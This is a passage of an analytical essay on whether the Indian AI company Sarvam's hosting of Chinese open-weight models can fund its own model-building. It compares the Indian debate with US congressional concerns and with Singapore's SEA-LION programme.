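Sarvam's emphasis on revenue is newer. In March, Kumar told Business Today that the company set itself technical goals "rather than financial goals" and that its focus was not on inventing business models. By November he was explaining the commercial logic of selling tokens. Sarvam has good reasons for this change, since it has new investors and a much larger model to pay for, but the statement that the motto is the same leaves the change out.

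### Can hosting pay for Indian models?

Kumar argues that selling access to other people's models will help Sarvam build its own. Some of his premises are much better supported than others.

The first is that Indian businesses will buy enough. Sarvam's reported traffic of 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggests strong demand, and would be worth Rs 230 crore to Rs 365 crore a year at list prices, depending on caching. But in March Mohapatra, the Lightspeed investor, told Business Today that all enterprise spending on AI in India was perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and in the low hundreds of millions at best. Rs 365 crore is about $39 million, which would be a surprisingly large share of that market for one model on one service. Mohapatra thinks the market could grow to tens of billions, so Sarvam may just be early. Much of the traffic also probably earns less than the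 list price.

Hosting must also make a profit. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its own service in 2025, Sarvam's traffic would occupy about 1,050 GPUs. Renting them for a year at Rs 200 per GPU per hour would cost Rs 184 crore, leaving between Rs 46 crore and Rs 181 crore before salaries and discounts. Newer chips and a more efficient model could increase this margin. Competition will put downward pressure on it, because any host can download the same weights and Sarvam already charges about the world price.

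By the same rough method as before, the final training run for a trillion-parameter model like Moonshot's Kimi K2 takes some 2.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost Rs 48 crore at Rs 200 an hour. The money for a year of hosting might cover that. But the final run is a small part of the work. Sarvam's first award contained more than 20 times as many GPU-hours as its two models seem to have needed for their final runs, and at that ratio a trillion-parameter model would cost about Rs 1,100 crore. Sarvam may not have used the whole award, so the true cost is probably between those two figures.

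Sarvam is funding the model it is training now with the roughly $349 million (Rs 3,300 crore) it has raised and with government support, not with hosting revenue. Hosting revenue matters more for its next model, because investors will want to see customers before they put in more money.

Nothing public obliges Sarvam to spend the profits on models, so the premise that it will rests on the founders' word. Their record since the launch is good. They released an upgraded Sarvam 105B within a week, and the larger model is under way. If hosting DeepSeek later makes money and a new Indian model loses it, some investors will ask why Sarvam continues to train models. MeitY could make further support conditional on an answer, which would do more for sovereignty than arguing about whose GPUs run Token Factory.

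The claim about skill has some basis. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write a great many trial answers before its developer can adjust the weights, so a large part of the computing is inference. A team that has learned to serve DeepSeek's model efficiently can also generate those answers efficiently. It learns much less from this work about choosing training text, designing a model or keeping a long training run stable.

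The cotton trade that Raghavan invoked is a discouraging precedent. Bombay's first cotton mill opened in the 1850s with British machinery, and Indian mills went on to win back much of the home market. Yet at independence in 1947, after nearly a century of running textile machines, India still imported most of them. The parallel is loose, because model weights are easier to study than looms and Sarvam has already trained its own models. But it does suggest that someone has to set out deliberately to develop the ability to build the technology, not just use it.

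### Will customers settle on the Chinese models?

The most serious objection to Kumar's argument is that Token Factory may take the customers that an Indian model would need. A customer that chooses DeepSeek this year will write instructions for it, test them and train staff on how it behaves. When Sarvam's larger model is released, the customer may see no reason to repeat that work.

Two facts weaken this. Indian companies were using Chinese models before Token Factory existed, so many of its customers would have chosen DeepSeek anyway, on a foreign server. Every text model in the catalogue also uses the same request format, so a developer can try Sarvam's new model by changing the model name in their code. Sarvam can therefore win over a Token Factory customer more easily than a customer of a host in California.

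The objection is stronger for regulated businesses. Mohapatra said in March that Sarvam could have an advantage in banking and finance because the rules often require local models, locally stored data and domestic hosting. Those rules kept many foreign services out. Token Factory now offers DeepSeek's model with local storage and domestic hosting, so only the preference for a local model still protects Sarvam 105B. Sarvam has thus enabled banks that could not have sent their customers' questions to DeepSeek to use DeepSeek's weights.

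This may still be the right decision for Sarvam, since Krutrim or another Indian host could have done the same and kept the revenue. But Sarvam's models will now have to compete on quality and price. Mohapatra made a similar point about large companies, which test suppliers against each other and give nobody a "default win". Customers can easily switch to the trillion-parameter model if it is good, but they will stay where they are if it is worse than the free Chinese weights beside it. Closing Token Factory would not have changed that for most of them.

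### What the policy critics would fund

Sarvam's choices follow partly from what the state chose to support. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to the policy of backing a few champions. They accept that models are a legitimate national priority, but they want India to judge its AI policy by the depth of its whole industry, including chips, software libraries, data banks, hosting and security products. They think an industrial policy should allow a great many experiments at all these levels and expect failures, and a committee that hands out scarce GPUs does neither very well.

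Their argument fits the idea of building ability, which is fragile when it depends on a core team as small as Sarvam's. A broader industry would have trained people who could replace that team if a foreign laboratory hired it away.

But many small experiments don't produce a large model. Dividing Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs among 400 teams would have given each about ten, enough for useful research but not for training a model of this size. India has also backed more than one builder. BharatGen, the university consortium, received Rs 989 crore in the Mission's third round, according to Business Today, about four times Sarvam's entire computing bill. The two writers are most persuasive about the work around the models, such as security auditing. It needs few GPUs, Indian customers need it whichever model they use, and it is odd that so few Indian companies do it.

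In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, objects to the Mission prioritising computing over data. He compares computing to a stove and data to ingredients, and notes that more than 40 per cent of the Mission's money goes to computing. He applies a standard test for subsidies by asking whether the same thing would happen without them. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and that a GPU bought today will be close to scrap in about eight years, so the subsidy mostly gains India a little time.

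He thinks data in Indian languages is getting scarcer for three reasons. Machine-written text is filling the web and making rare words and regional usage less common. The last fluent speakers of some languages are dying. Privacy law, which he supports, makes collecting human material more expensive. He would spend any additional money on paid recordings of unwritten languages, on digitizing court records, land records and All India Radio's tapes, and on setting clear rules for who owns the data that public services generate. Bhashini, the government's translation platform, reportedly handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026, and he regrets that India treats it only as a service and not also as a record of its languages.

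The June cut-off exposes a gap in this argument. A falling price helps only those whom the seller is willing to supply, and a government might reasonably pay for computing now in case it can't buy it later. But the Mission's subsidy doesn't secure the supply either, because it pays for time on imported American chips. It did buy experience in training models, which has a value Sahdev leaves out.

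His proposal to hold the recordings publicly also raises a problem he does not discuss. If anyone can download them, DeepSeek and Google could train on them too, and their models would get better at Marathi. Indian users would benefit, but Sarvam would lose its best reason for existing. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether India wants AI that works well in its languages or an Indian company that makes it.

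Bordoloi is the most hopeful of the critics because he asks for less. He thinks the race to build frontier models is too crowded, expensive and fast for a newcomer. India did well from the internet through outsourcing and software services, without reinventing the computer or the network, and he sees that as a template for AI. On this view, Token Factory is an early step in the right direction.

This is plausible as economics, but it doesn't address the main worry about sovereignty, which is that a foreign supplier could cut off access. India's software exporters prospered on American operating systems and chips because nobody cut them off, but in June 2026 the United States cut off access to Fable 5. Open weights make Bordoloi's route safer, since an Indian service company can keep the model it works with, but it would still need someone else to make new ones.

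### The view from Washington

In a report dated 20 November, five days before Krishnan cleared Sarvam, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of model. They called the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies named include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, reasons that would be familiar to Sarvam.

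The chairs want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. The worry that customers will become dependent on these models thus also exists in the United States, which has far more AI companies than India.

The two governments' positions differ partly because they have different alternatives. An American agency that gives up DeepSeek can use a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, under American law. An Indian ministry that gives up DeepSeek must choose between a less capable Indian model and an American one that Washington might withdraw. Using Chinese weights makes India dependent on China in some ways, but it also protects India if the United States cuts off access. The security evidence supports some of the American caution, especially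 about agents with wide powers, but it doesn't show that a downloaded Chinese model threatens India's continued access more than a closed American one does.

The report's recommendations are not law, but they could matter to Sarvam's customers. An Indian software company that writes code for an American federal contractor might have to prove that it had not used Kimi or DeepSeek. Washington could also make "trusted partner" status, or a supply of Nvidia chips, depend on avoiding Chinese models. There is no sign that it has, but the United States has more leverage over Sarvam than China does, because Sarvam can keep DeepSeek's old weights and will always need new GPUs.

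Krishnan said in Washington that both sides wanted to avoid depending on any single country, but six of the eight models Bordoloi counted in Sarvam's catalogue were Chinese. As an inexpensive precaution, Sarvam could add more American and European open-weight models alongside Gemma, even if few customers chose them at first, so that businesses had alternatives if either China or the United States caused problems.

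### Singapore's Chinese base

Singapore has gone further than hosting a Chinese model and has built a national model from one. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first ones from scratch in 2023, with three and seven billion parameters. Later versions started from the weights of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the programme released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on text in the region's languages.

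This model would not count as a national model under South Korea's rule, and it ranks with Sarvam-M on the scale of local origin. Singapore seems to accept this. It controls where the data goes and can run its copy for as long as it likes. It has also learned to adapt a general model to Malay, Tamil and Thai, and has developed tests to check the result. This approach is close to what Sahdev recommends, since most of the local effort goes into language data while someone else pays for the expensive base model.

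Singapore can protect its programme against a cut-off by changing suppliers. The programme has moved from Meta's models to Google's to Alibaba's, and could presumably move again within months if Alibaba stopped releasing its weights. This works as long as at least one capable developer gives its weights away, but if they all stopped, Singapore would be left improving an old model.

India has two reasons to want more than this. With 1.4 billion people, it can spread the cost of training a model over far more users than Singapore, which has six million. It has also quarrelled with both superpowers, so it has more to fear if neither shares its best models. Whether guarding against that is worth the cost depends on how likely it is, which MeitY has not publicly tried to estimate. A cheaper policy would combine the two approaches. India would use and adapt whatever good weights are available,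 as Singapore does and as Token Factory makes easier, and would pay a small number of teams to stay in practice at training from scratch. The subsidy would then pay for maintaining that skill, and the government could judge Sarvam by whether it still had it, whatever else the company sold.
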